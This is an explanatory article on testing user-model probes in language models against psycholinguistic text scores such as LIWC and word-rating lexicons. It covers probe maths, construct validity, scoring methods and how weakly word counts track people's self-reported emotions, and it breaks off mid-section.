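# Using psycholinguistic scores of user text to check what probes say a language model represents about its users

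## What a user-model probe claims, and what would count as checking it

A traveller asks a chatbot for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, but doesn't mention being anxious. The traveller may be afraid of flying, curious, or asking for somebody else. The chatbot's reply is only partial evidence of whether its language model represents the traveller as anxious. The model might offer reassurance to everyone who mentions turbulence, or give a dry list of breathing exercises even when it represents the user as afraid.

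Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained models, and one of their tools is the probe. As a language model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from these activations. What the activations encode about the user is called the user model, and a probe that predicts a fact about the user is a user-model probe. The fact can be a lasting trait, such as age or gender, or a user state, which is a passing condition such as stress, sadness or confusion. Probes for user states are harder to test, because testing an anxiety probe, for example, requires knowing which users were actually anxious.

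Psycholinguistics, which relates the way people use words to what goes on in their minds, offers an easily obtained substitute for that knowledge. Programs such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) score a text by counting words from fixed lists. A researcher can run one over the user's messages, use the score as the label (the value treated as correct), and see how often the probe agrees. This is appealing because the score comes from outside the model, but whether agreement would validate the probe is less clear and depends on what the probe is supposed to detect.

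### How a linear probe reads activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a series of processing steps called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that, in each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Because information moves only forwards, only the vector at the last token can combine information from the whole message, so researchers often look there for a summary of the user.

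*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to neuroscience studies that apply linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. With a language model the scan is perfect, since a researcher can read the value of every artificial neuron. The probe receives only those values, not the text.

The usual probe is linear. Write h for the vector of activations at one layer and one token. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a single number b, and it computes

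p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so w defines a direction in the space of activations and w·h measures how far along that direction the message lies. The sigmoid converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from a gender probe trained on a small Llama model. A neutral question produced a sum of about +2.75, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.94 probability of "male". A message containing "as a dad of three" produced +5.5, or 0.996, and "as a mum of three" produced 0, or 0.50. The two phrases moved the sum by equal amounts in opposite directions from a starting point that was strongly male. Readers of the post found the 0.50 absurd because they took it to mean that the model had judged a mother to be half male.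 A probe's probability depends on its offset b as well as on the message, so the change between two versions of a message is often easier to interpret than either reading alone.

Fitting w and b takes a set of texts with labels, say y = 1 for anxious and y = 0 for calm. The researcher runs each text through the model, leaves the model itself unchanged, stores h, and then searches for the w and b that minimise

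−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could memorise the texts it is fitted to, because a model can have thousands of activations per token while the researcher may have only a few thousand texts. Statisticians call this method logistic regression with L2 regularisation. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses it to detect harmful behaviour in AI agents, after putting every activation on a common scale. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used to fit it.

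A simpler method needs no optimisation. It computes w by averaging the activations over the anxious texts and subtracting the average over the calm texts. *Neural Transparency* (2025) notes that directions of this sort need less data than trained probes and no classifier training. However, w also reflects any other average difference between the two sets. If the anxious texts are also longer, w partly detects length. Logistic regression can have the same problem when length helps it to predict the labels.

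Both methods assume that the model stores the property along a straight line in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for that assumption, which is mixed. Researchers have found linear directions for sentiment, the latitude of cities and political perspective, but models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The survey's most relevant case is a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, but linear probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% on the same model, so the information was stored linearly under a different description. An anxiety probe could fail for the same reason if a model sorted users by something like "needs reassurance" and had no separate direction for anxiety.

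### The dashboard study

User-model probing took its present form in a 2024 study from Harvard University, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Yida Chen and colleagues. Chatbots appear to adjust their answers to each user, sometimes by telling people what they probably want to hear. Because language models' explanations of their own workings are unreliable, the team built a display beside the chat window that showed users how the model represented them and let them change that representation. The display covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which are all lasting facts about a person rather than temporary states.

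Real conversations with users whose attributes are known are scarce, so the team had ChatGPT and Llama play the users. A prompt told the model to write as, for example, an older adult or a person with a high-school education, and that instruction served as the conversation's label. To train "reading probes", the researchers added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the end of each conversation, as if the chatbot were about to state its view. They trained these probes on the activations at the last token of the added words, where the model would have to give its answer. They trained a second set, the "control probes", on the last token of the user's own message, without the added words. They used the control probes for steering, which means changing the activations along the probe's direction (h becomes h + c·w, where c is the chosen strength) to see whether the model's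 behaviour changes.

A reading probe shows what the model can work out about a user when the text prompts it to, while a control probe shows what is already present as the model begins to reply. A model might well compute "anxious" when prompted to name the user's mood, but not while answering a question about turbulence.

The probes accurately identified users' attributes in role-played conversations. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up poster by Chen, Wu and colleagues, tested probes trained only on synthetic users on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. The probes classified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. Across 120 requests, steering the model by editing its user representation had the same effect on its answers as telling it outright who the user was. As the team raised the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status step by step, the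 prices of the items it suggested also rose. Chen and colleagues report directions that represent user attributes in several open-weight chatbots, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

The 89.5% figure is close to what a simple classifier has scored from wording alone. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) presents a large collection of Reddit comments, with gender labels taken from the short self-descriptions that users attach to their names and from remarks such as "I'm female". Of its 3,084 users with a known gender, 1,753 were men, so always answering "male" would score 57%. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and short phrases scored 89.3%. The two percentages don't come from a matched experiment, and the classifier could draw on far more text than a chatbot sees in a conversation, since these users had written two to three thousand comments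 each on average. Still, the result shows that wording contains a good deal of information about gender that any method could use. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the results of four influential probing studies, one of them on user demographics, with what the input text alone predicts, and found that some of the studies' claims hold up while the text itself largely explains others.

*What gives you away* extended the method from demographic traits to a state by training a mood probe alongside the four demographic ones. It then tested the probes on 520 pairs of messages that differed in a single feature. Adding one emoji flipped the mood reading in half of the relevant pairs. The author says the mood probe only partly separates the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. In the turbulence request, which comes from the same post, adding one emoji moved the gender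 reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female and shifted the reply towards anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the anxious framing disappeared. The author stresses that this is a single example, but in it the chatbot treated the traveller as nervous because of a direction that tracks gender. Someone who saw only the reply would have concluded that the model had detected fear.

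### What role-played labels leave open

The Reddit test matters because the training labels don't describe real people. When a language model plays an anxious user, the label "anxious" records the instruction the model was given, and the text shows how the model writes when it follows that instruction.

Simulated users also write differently from real ones. In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier could tell their messages apart with an AUC of 0.88. (AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same customer-service tasks. They scored similarity in communication style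 out of 100, partly using LIWC. Separate batches of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another, while Qwen3-235B, among the closest simulators, scored 60.8. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and they lacked realistic frustration. They changed course without objecting when an agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The comparison may understate the gap, because the human participants were also playing customers from written instructions.

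The training data for an anxiety probe should include frustrated and ambiguous messages, because real distress often shows in clipped or indirect writing. If the probe was trained on fluent role-play, its training data may contain no such messages.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) tested four models' demographic role-play against 3,200 participants across 16 identities and found that the models misrepresented groups and erased the variety within them. Chen and colleagues included non-binary users in their first dataset but removed the category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

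This makes the test circular. One language model follows an instruction to write as an anxious user, another reads the text, and a probe on the second recovers the instruction. High accuracy then shows that the two models associate similar writing with anxiety, and that association may be a stereotype. The Reddit comments avoided this circularity for gender, which people can state in a word and which stays the same from month to month. Few people attach their current stress level to their username, so text scores might help check probes for states like stress.

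### Construct, reliability, validity

Psychologists cannot see anxiety either. They call it a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly in the way one measures height. Researchers always work with a measure of the construct, such as a questionnaire, a pulse rate, or a count of worried words. The distinction between measure and construct matters when somebody writes "the users' anxiety" but means a word count.

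Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same case, and validity is how far it captures the construct it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. If a tired participant ticks the wrong box on an anxiety questionnaire, the error is random and tends to average out with repetition. Repetition won't correct a questionnaire that asks about a racing heart, because everyone who has just climbed the stairs will score high. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), an unreliable measure may need only a better implementation of a sound idea, whereas an invalid one may be measuring something else quite well.

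LIWC and a probe on a fixed model each return the same number every time they process the same text, which can make them seem more reliable than they are. It would be fairer to test whether the reading holds steady across several messages that one person writes in one mood, or across rewordings that don't change the mood. In *What gives you away*, writing "I am" for "I'm" barely changed any probe's reading, which is a good sign. The emoji result is harder to classify, because an emoji can be real evidence of mood.

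Validity comes in degrees and depends on the context. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this view of validity from the social sciences to computational systems. The two standard tests that matter most for probes are convergent validity, which is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which is whether it can be distinguished from measures of different constructs. Comparing a probe with a text score tests only convergent validity, and the result can mislead without a discriminant test.

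Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a demonstration that also applies to the traveller. Let T be 1 when a user is anxious and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when the message is about something frightening and 0 otherwise. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe gives anxious users 1 or 1.5 and calm users 0 or 0.5, so it ranks every anxious user above every calm one, as the first does, and both have an AUROC of 1. But the second probe's output also rises when a calm person mentions a plane crash. Accuracy against the labels doesn't distinguish the probes, so the test has to hold T fixed and change N. In Klein's experiments with real models, when the unwanted attribute was correlated with the target in the training data, probes of equivalent accuracy differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to that attribute in three of the four settings tested.

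### Five quantities and three meanings of "valid"

To say what a text score could check, one has to keep five things apart:

- **U**, the user's real state at the moment of writing.
- **X**, the text the user wrote.
- **S(X)**, the text score that a method such as LIWC computes from X.
- **B**, the model's belief about the user's state.
- **P**, the probe's output.

U is a property of a person, and the model can get information about it only from X. S is computed directly from X and P from the model's activations on X, so neither uses any other information about the user. S and P can therefore agree because of something in the text that has nothing to do with U, which limits what their agreement can prove.

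B, what the model believes about the user, is difficult to check because nobody observes it directly, and some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a workable standard, in which an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, stays coherent when the same content is reworded, works the same way across subjects, and guides the model's output. They were writing about beliefs that a sentence is true, but the standard also fits a belief that a user is anxious. They also explain why accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that seemed to read whether a model took statements to be true. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had relied on something that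 only coincided with truth in the original data. For user attributes, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, in *Reading Between the Prompts*, look for B in both the model's internals and its answers to targeted questions about the user. A model's revealed belief is what it takes a user to be, judged from its answers to follow-up requests.

"The probe is valid" can therefore mean that P matches U, that P matches B, or that P matches S. Four invented messages about the flight show how one of these can be true when another is false. The entries for B and P are also invented.

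| Message and writer | U | S | B | P | P agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which seats feel turbulence least?" (a frightened flyer) | anxious | low | calm | low | B and S |
| "My son is terrified of flying and panics at every bump. What helps?" (a relaxed parent) | calm | high | calm | high | S only |
| "I've checked the forecast nine times since breakfast. Which seats are best?" (a frightened flyer) | anxious | low | anxious | high | U and B |
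| "Dying of fear over this flight lol, any tips" (someone joking) | calm | high | anxious | high | B and S |

The parent and the forecast-checker are the worrying cases, because comparing the probe with the text score gives the wrong verdict in both. With the parent, the probe responds to frightened words regardless of whose fear they describe, as the mood probe in *What gives you away* seems to do in part. Its reading is wrong about both the person and the model, but it counts as correct because it matches the text score. With the forecast-checker, the probe detects an inference that the model did make, from behaviour that no list of anxiety words contains, but its reading counts as an error because it differs from the text score.

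Which match matters depends on how the probe will be used. Someone who wants to detect users in distress needs P to match U, while someone building a dashboard needs P to match B, even where B is wrong. If the model mistakes a joking user for an anxious one, the dashboard should show "anxious", because that belief will shape the reply. A probe that reported the user's actual state would be wrong for this purpose. Hardly anyone wants P to match S for its own sake, since S can only be a stand-in for U or B.

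How good a stand-in does it have to be? Simple algebra gives a rather discouraging answer. Suppose that P correlates with S at r₁ and S correlates with U at r₂. The correlation between P and U can then lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If r₁ = 0.7, which would look like strong agreement between probe and text score, and r₂ = 0.3 for the link between text score and real state, the correlation between the probe and the user's real state could be anything from −0.47 to 0.89. The two figures guarantee a positive correlation between P and U only if r₁² + r₂² exceeds 1. This requires both correlations to be above about 0.71, or one to be high enough to make up for a weaker one. The same formula holds with B in place of U. Agreement between a probe and a text score is therefore evidence for the probe only to the extent that the score is close to what the probe is supposed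 to read.

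## How user-state scores are computed from text

Scoring a message for anxiety requires choosing which features of the text to measure and what to compare the result with. LIWC counts words from fixed lists. Other methods average people's ratings of words, measure sentence length, or pass the message to a trained model. The methods also differ in how much they have in common with the language model being tested. If a score and the model make the same mistake, a probe can agree with the score and still be wrong about the user.

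### Counting words with LIWC

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, trace LIWC to James Pennebaker and colleagues, who wanted to automate part of their work on essays by people who had experienced trauma. The current version, LIWC-22, has more than 100 word lists, which its makers call dictionaries. They contain whole words, word stems and emoticons. The program checks every word of a text against a list and reports the dictionary score

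S = 100 × (matching words / all words).

LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words. The speech scores 5.0 for positive emotion and 1.0 for affiliation, which are the percentages of its words on each list. One word can count on several lists. "Celebrate" is both a positive-emotion word and an achievement word, and every anger word is also a negative-emotion word. If a probe agrees with both the anger score and the negative-emotion score, the two results are therefore partly based on the same words.

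Other programs apply different arithmetic to the same lists. *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons*, a manual page for the Team Communication Toolkit, which scores conversations, gives the rate in older versions as (count / length) × (length / 100). As printed, this formula reduces to count / 100, so a long message scores higher just for being long. Newer versions report the raw count. The package also uses LIWC's 2007 lists unless the researcher supplies newer ones, so it is worth checking what a paper means by "LIWC score".

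A word count does not depend on the model being probed. It uses no activations or learned weights, and the only input it shares with the probe is the user's message. Anyone can check a score by listing the words that matched.

Custom word lists can be a little less independent of language models. The word-suggestion feature in LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* draws on pre-trained models. In *The Grievance Dictionary*, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) built lists for assessing threats of violence, starting from 1,951 words that 13 people suggested. They expanded these partly with GloVe, a program that had learned from six billion words of text which words occur in similar contexts. Language models learn from the same kind of pattern. Then 2,318 people rated the candidate words, so the final lists also depended on human judgement.

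### One message scored by hand

Take an invented message of 30 words, counting "I'm" and "hasn't" as one word each:

"I'm nervous about my flight tomorrow. The forecast mentions storms along the whole route, and the airline hasn't replied. Is it safe to fly, or should I change my ticket?"

Suppose the anxiety list has six entries: afraid, anxious, nervous, panic, scared and worried. One word matches.

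| Version of the message | All words | Matches | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Nervous" becomes "uneasy" | 30 | 0 | 0.0 |
| "I'm not nervous about my flight..." | 31 | 1 | 3.2 |
| First sentence only | 6 | 1 | 16.7 |

Swapping in a near-synonym hardly changed the meaning but reduced the score to zero. Adding "not" reversed the meaning, but the score moved by only a tenth of a point, and only because the message got longer. Cutting the message to its first sentence multiplied the score by five, although this added nothing about being afraid. A real list is much longer than six words and would probably include "uneasy", but it would have the same problems with negation and length. The Team Communication Toolkit manual warns that "I am not happy" counts as positive.

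LIWC can misread single words. "Mad" is on its anger list, but people can also be mad for somebody. LIWC's developers expect such errors to average out over a long text, because a happy writer will generally use several positive words and few other anger words. A chat message is too short for this. In a 30-word message, the score can only be 0, 3.3, 6.7 and so on. The real users in the conversational-search comparison described earlier averaged 12.8 words per message, and at that length one match adds nearly eight points. LIWC's developers advise scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, and the toolkit's manual puts the minimum at 100. To reach 100 words, a researcher would have to pool about eight of these users' messages, and a user's mood may well change over that many.

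Technical vocabulary can also produce misleading scores, and people ask chatbots many technical questions. The Grievance Dictionary's murder list includes "kill" and "fatal", so a programmer who asks "How do I kill a process that hangs after a fatal error?" would score 16.7% for murder (2 of 12 words). Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 43 software-engineering papers that used LIWC and found recurring concern about such vocabulary, but 26 of the papers included no formal evaluation of LIWC on their material.

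### Rating words instead of listing them

A word-rating list gives each word a number, whereas a plain word list only includes or excludes it. The number usually rates the word on one of three scales: valence (how negative or positive it is), arousal (how calm or excited) or concreteness (how abstract or tangible).

*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) lists about 55,000 English words and phrases, rated for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the word suggests). Mohammad asked for nine raters per word, who chose a value from −3 to 3, and discarded anyone who got more than a fifth of the check questions wrong. He then averaged the answers for each word and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. To test reliability, he split each word's raters into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages, which gave 0.99 for valence and 0.98 for arousal. These correlations show that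 people agree about how to rate words, but they don't measure how reliably the words in a message reveal its writer's mood.

The text score is an average of the ratings. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) weights each word's rating by how often the word occurs and divides by the number of words in the post:

V = Σ (count of word × rating of word) / all words.

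Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, instead average the ratings of the listed words in a text, and also record how many listed words it contains. Dividing by all words makes every unrated word pull the score towards zero. This is harmless on a scale where zero is neutral, but makes no sense on a scale from 1 to 9.

Suppose six words in the flight message have ratings: nervous −0.6, storms −0.5, ticket 0.1, flight 0.2, fly 0.3 and safe 0.8. Their sum is 0.3, so their average is 0.05, which is very slightly positive. "Safe" outweighs "nervous", even though the writer is asking whether the flight is safe. If "uneasy" is rated −0.5, replacing "nervous" with it only raises the average to 0.07. Ratings therefore fix the synonym problem, but the negation still has no effect because "not" has no rating here. Some tools add rules to the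 ratings. According to *SentimentArcs* (2021), VADER has ratings for over 7,500 words and treats "AMAZING" differently from "amazing".

Mohammad told raters to choose the answer most English speakers would agree with. For an older list of 13,915 words by Warriner and colleagues, participants rated how they felt while reading each word, according to *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*. Neither set of ratings measures the state people are in when they write a word. Concreteness is an even less direct measure of a user's state, because a message full of abstract words may come from a confused user or from a philosopher. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses concreteness ratings for 40,000 words, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very tangible), and *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) includes concreteness among nine ratings for 5,553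 words.

Researchers can also turn ratings back into a list by choosing a cut-off. Van der Vegt and colleagues made one list of the 3,643 words with an average fit of at least 7 out of 10, and another of the 7,588 words with an average of at least 5. Their third version keeps all 20,502 words and averages their ratings, so one text can have three different scores for the same category.

Ratings by people are as independent of the probed model as a word count, but some ratings come from language models. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), for example, obtained valence and arousal estimates for phrases from ChatGPT-4o. A researcher who wants an independent check has to find out whether people or a model produced the ratings.

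### Choosing a reference population

Is 3.3% a lot of anxiety words? Nobody can tell without knowing how often other people use them. The usual remedy is a z-score,

z = (S − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average score in a reference population and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around that average. Choosing the population and computing these two numbers is called norming.

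Suppose that general web writing has an average score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The flight message then has z = (3.3 − 0.3) / 1.0 = 3.0. Suppose also that messages to an airline's help desk have an average of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Compared with those, the same message has z = (3.3 − 2.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, changing the comparison group moves the message from above the 99th percentile to about the 69th.

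Whether the choice of reference population affects a probe's result depends on how the researcher uses the scores. If all messages are normed against the same population, their order doesn't change, so neither does the correlation between z-score and probe. But a researcher who labels every message above z = 1 as anxious will label this one anxious when it is normed against web writing and calm when it is normed against help desk messages. The probe's measured accuracy then depends partly on the choice of population. Norming each topic separately also changes the order of the messages, which can be useful because it corrects for the frightened vocabulary that nearly everyone uses about turbulence.

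Receptiviti, a company that sells LIWC-based scoring, shows in its documentation how scores depend on the reference population. The sentence "Text to be normed differently" scores 19.7 for sociability against written norms and 15.6 against spoken ones. When the reference population is only two sentences, each of the eight personality scores shown is either 0 or 100.

A score of zero is not necessarily neutral. In *When are We Worried?*, Mohammad (2026) scored tweets by subtracting the percentage of words associated with calmness from the percentage associated with anxiety. The average score was −15.13, so a tweet scoring −10 would look calm but be more anxious than average. Averages varied by 3.9 points over the day, from −17.4 around noon to −13.5 at 8 a.m. Replacing one neutral word with an anxiety word in a 30-word message raises its score by almost as much, 3.3 points. Mohammad averaged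 over huge numbers of tweets and explicitly made no inferences about individuals.

LIWC-22 reports its four summary measures, Analytical Thinking, Clout, Authenticity and Emotional Tone, as percentiles from 1 to 99, which it computes by combining several word categories and standardising the result. It leaves a measure blank when a text contains too little information to score, as with the single word "Stop". The exact algorithms are proprietary, although LIWC's makers refer users to the research articles behind them, and Sajadi and colleagues call the summary measures the program's only non-transparent part. LIWC's makers first derived Authenticity from studies of people induced to lie or tell the truth, but they now think it has more to do with how closely people monitor what they say.

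Norming on simulated users could bias the scores. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), Wordsworth's poems had a median Tone of 62.75, while GPT-4o's imitations of him had a median of 85.02. Poetry is very different from customer service messages, but if simulated users are similarly upbeat, an ordinary human message will seem negative by comparison.

### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its sentences and words. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, gives the result as a year of American schooling:

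grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The flight message has 30 words, three sentences and 41 syllables, so it scores at grade 4.4. If the user leaves out the punctuation, as people often do in chat, the program counts one sentence and the grade rises to 12.2.

These formulas are independent of the probed model, but they don't measure a user state. They might serve as a rough sign of a user's education or effort. They are a poor choice for confusion or mental overload, because a hurried user might write in fragments or in one very long sentence, and the formulas give these opposite scores.

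### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Word lists miss emotion that depends on how words combine. *Emotion Detection from Text* (2012) gives the example "I avoided an accident", where "accident" counts as negative but the event was good news. The alternative is to collect texts that people have labelled with emotions and fit a classifier to them. It represents each text as a list of numbers x, gives each emotion k its own weights w and offset b, and outputs

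p(k) = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The probabilities add up to 1 across the available emotions. If "neutral" isn't one of them, the classifier has to score a request for a train timetable as a mixture of emotions such as joy, anger and fear, even if the request expresses none of them.

With only two categories, this is the same calculation as the linear probe's, but with a different x. For the probe, x is the probed model's activations. In an older emotion classifier, x might be word counts, and the classifier is independent of the probed model as long as people supplied the labels. Newer classifiers are often pre-trained language models fine-tuned on emotion labels, so their x is another model's activations. If that model learned from much the same web text as the probed one, the two models are likely to share some errors. Annotators can only record how a message comes across, so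 a classifier fitted to their labels predicts perceived emotion and will miss distress that a user hides well.

### Language models as raters

A language model can also score the text. The researcher prompts it with the message and a question such as "How anxious is the writer, from 0 to 10?", and records the number in the reply. If the model's output probabilities are available, the researcher can instead compute the average score Σ k × p(k), where p(k) is the probability the model assigns to score k. This gives a finer scale than a single whole number. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this passive analysis of existing text from active assessment, in which the model interviews the person.

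A language model scoring text can handle negation, as in "not nervous", and can distinguish a frightened parent from one whose son is frightened. However, its score depends on the question it is given. "How anxious is the writer?" and "How anxious does this sound?" should get different answers for a joke about dying of fear. *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items Using the Information-Determined Scoring (IDS) Framework* (2025), which scores free-text answers about depression, notes that automated scoring typically needs either a detailed rubric or a large set of texts that people have labelled. Its framework applies several scoring methods to each answer to produce candidate items that measure the same construct as an established questionnaire.

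A language-model rater is less independent of the probed model than the other methods are. It may have learned from the same text and been trained in similar ways to be reassuring. If both models take an emoji as a sign of nerves, agreement between the rater and the probe only shows that the models share this habit, as it can with role-played labels. Choosing a rater from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the rater is the probed model itself, the score is evidence of what that model believes and can't serve as an outside check on the user's actual state.

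The choice is awkward because it involves a tradeoff between independence and accuracy. Wahle and colleagues expect trained classifiers and language models to be more accurate than word lists on a single utterance, but consider lists sufficient for trends across many texts. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, tells researchers not to draw inferences about a single sentence from the emotion associations of its words, which is what testing a probe message by message with word lists would require.

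### A proposal to give the scores to the model

A September 2025 LessWrong post proposed a different use for psycholinguistic scores. A user's prompt would be given z-scores on measures such as uncertainty, dependence and overload, and these would be added to the model's context, the text it processes before replying. The model could then adapt its style without retraining.

The study simulated five customer-service conversations, each with a customer in a different psychological state, such as anxiety about a missing package. Five language models compared the replies written with and without the scores, and rated them from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, reassurance, clarity and responsiveness. The replies written with the scores won every comparison. Average helpfulness rose from 7.52 to 9.36 and reassurance from 7.32 to 9.28, with similar gains for the other two qualities.

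The author calls the findings preliminary, says that larger evaluations with human judges are needed, and discloses having co-founded the firm that holds the exclusive commercial rights to LIWC. The z-scores used norms for spoken conversation. Because the study only compared using scores with using none, it can't show whether the scores had to be accurate. A note that the customer is anxious might produce a warmer reply even when the customer isn't anxious. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, a study of depression detection, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) controlled for this kind of effect by shuffling real LIWC profiles among participants, so that the profiles no longer matched the people. They found limited evidence that LIWC gave their classifiers a stable gain. The same shuffle would be easy to run on the customer-service conversations.

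The experiment tested the quality of replies, but did not train a probe, read activations or compare the scores with what the model already represented about the customer. Better replies could mean that the model had not represented the customer's anxiety, or that it had represented the anxiety but needed a prompt to act on it. A probe could help separate these explanations, but only if it read the activations before the scores entered the context, because afterwards it could detect the inserted numbers instead.

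## How closely text scores follow what people report feeling

The customers in that experiment were simulated, so researchers could not compare their scores with real feelings. To test a text score on real people, researchers ask them how they feel, score what they wrote or said at about the same time, and correlate the two. If people's reports are a fair measure of their state, this correlation estimates r₂, the correlation between text score and real state in the earlier formula. For word lists, r₂ ranges from about zero to one third and is lowest when the text most resembles ordinary chat.

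### People writing about their own worries

Kleinberg, van der Vegt and Mozes (2020), in *Measuring Emotions in the COVID-19 Real World Worry Dataset*, tested word counting under favourable conditions. On 6 and 7 April 2020, during the first lockdown, they asked 2,500 UK residents to rate their worry and eight emotions from 1 to 9. Participants then wrote two texts about how they felt at that moment, a long one of at least 500 characters and a tweet-sized one of at most 240. The long texts averaged 128 tokens and the short ones 28. The researchers scored both texts with the 2015 version of LIWC and correlated each score with the matching rating.

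| Rating and LIWC word list | Long texts | Short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and anxiety words | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Worry and anxiety words | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Anger and anger words | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Happiness and positive-emotion words | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Sadness and sadness words | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains. The anxiety score therefore explains about 10% of the variance in reported anxiety for long texts and 3% for short ones, and the other scores explain less. This makes a probe's agreement with these scores weak evidence that it tracks what people report feeling. By the earlier formula, a probe's correlation with the anxiety score would have to exceed 0.94 on the long texts, or 0.98 on the short ones, to guarantee any positive correlation with reported anxiety.

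Chat messages can be shorter still: the real search users described earlier averaged about 13 words, less than half the length of the short texts. For a rough idea of what happens at that length, suppose that extra words simply average out random noise. The correlation for a text of n words then follows

r² = c² × n / (n + a),

where c is the correlation with unlimited text and a sets how fast the noise averages out. The two anxiety correlations give a ≈ 250 and c ≈ 0.57, which puts the correlation for a 13-word message at about 0.13. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of text differed in more than length. People used the long texts to describe their worries, but often used the short ones to call for solidarity or tell others to stay at home.

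Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted regressions that predicted the ratings from the 1,000 most frequent words. These explained up to 16% of the variance on long texts, equivalent to a correlation of 0.4, but almost none on short texts, so LIWC's word lists aren't the only reason for the weak results on tweets. The best regression had an average error for worry of 1.26 points on the nine-point scale, which the paper reports as coming within 14% of people's actual ratings. That is only slightly better than the error of about 1.4 points on short texts, where the regressions had learned essentially nothing. Their error was still small because most people gave fairly similar worry ratings.

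The emotion ratings overlapped heavily, with reported fear correlating at 0.78 with anxiety and 0.70 with worry. A text score that tracks reported anxiety in this dataset could be tracking fear or general distress, and so could a probe that agrees with the score.

### When nobody asks about feelings

Most people who write to a chatbot haven't been asked about their emotions, so social media posts are a closer comparison than answers to such questions. The correlations for posts are lower. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared emotion-word frequencies with self-reported emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.2.

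Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...*, ran four experience-sampling studies, in which young adults reported how they felt several times a day. The emotion words in participants' Facebook posts neither predicted their reported feelings nor were predicted by them. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did predict how the writers felt, so the posts evidently contained information about emotion that word counting missed.

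*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) compared answers about feelings with ordinary typing by the same people. Sixty Dutch speakers received ten short surveys a day for two weeks. After each survey, an app invited them to record a voice message about what they had been doing and how it made them feel. A special keyboard captured whatever they typed in the half hour before and after. The recordings averaged 61 words and the typed text 82.

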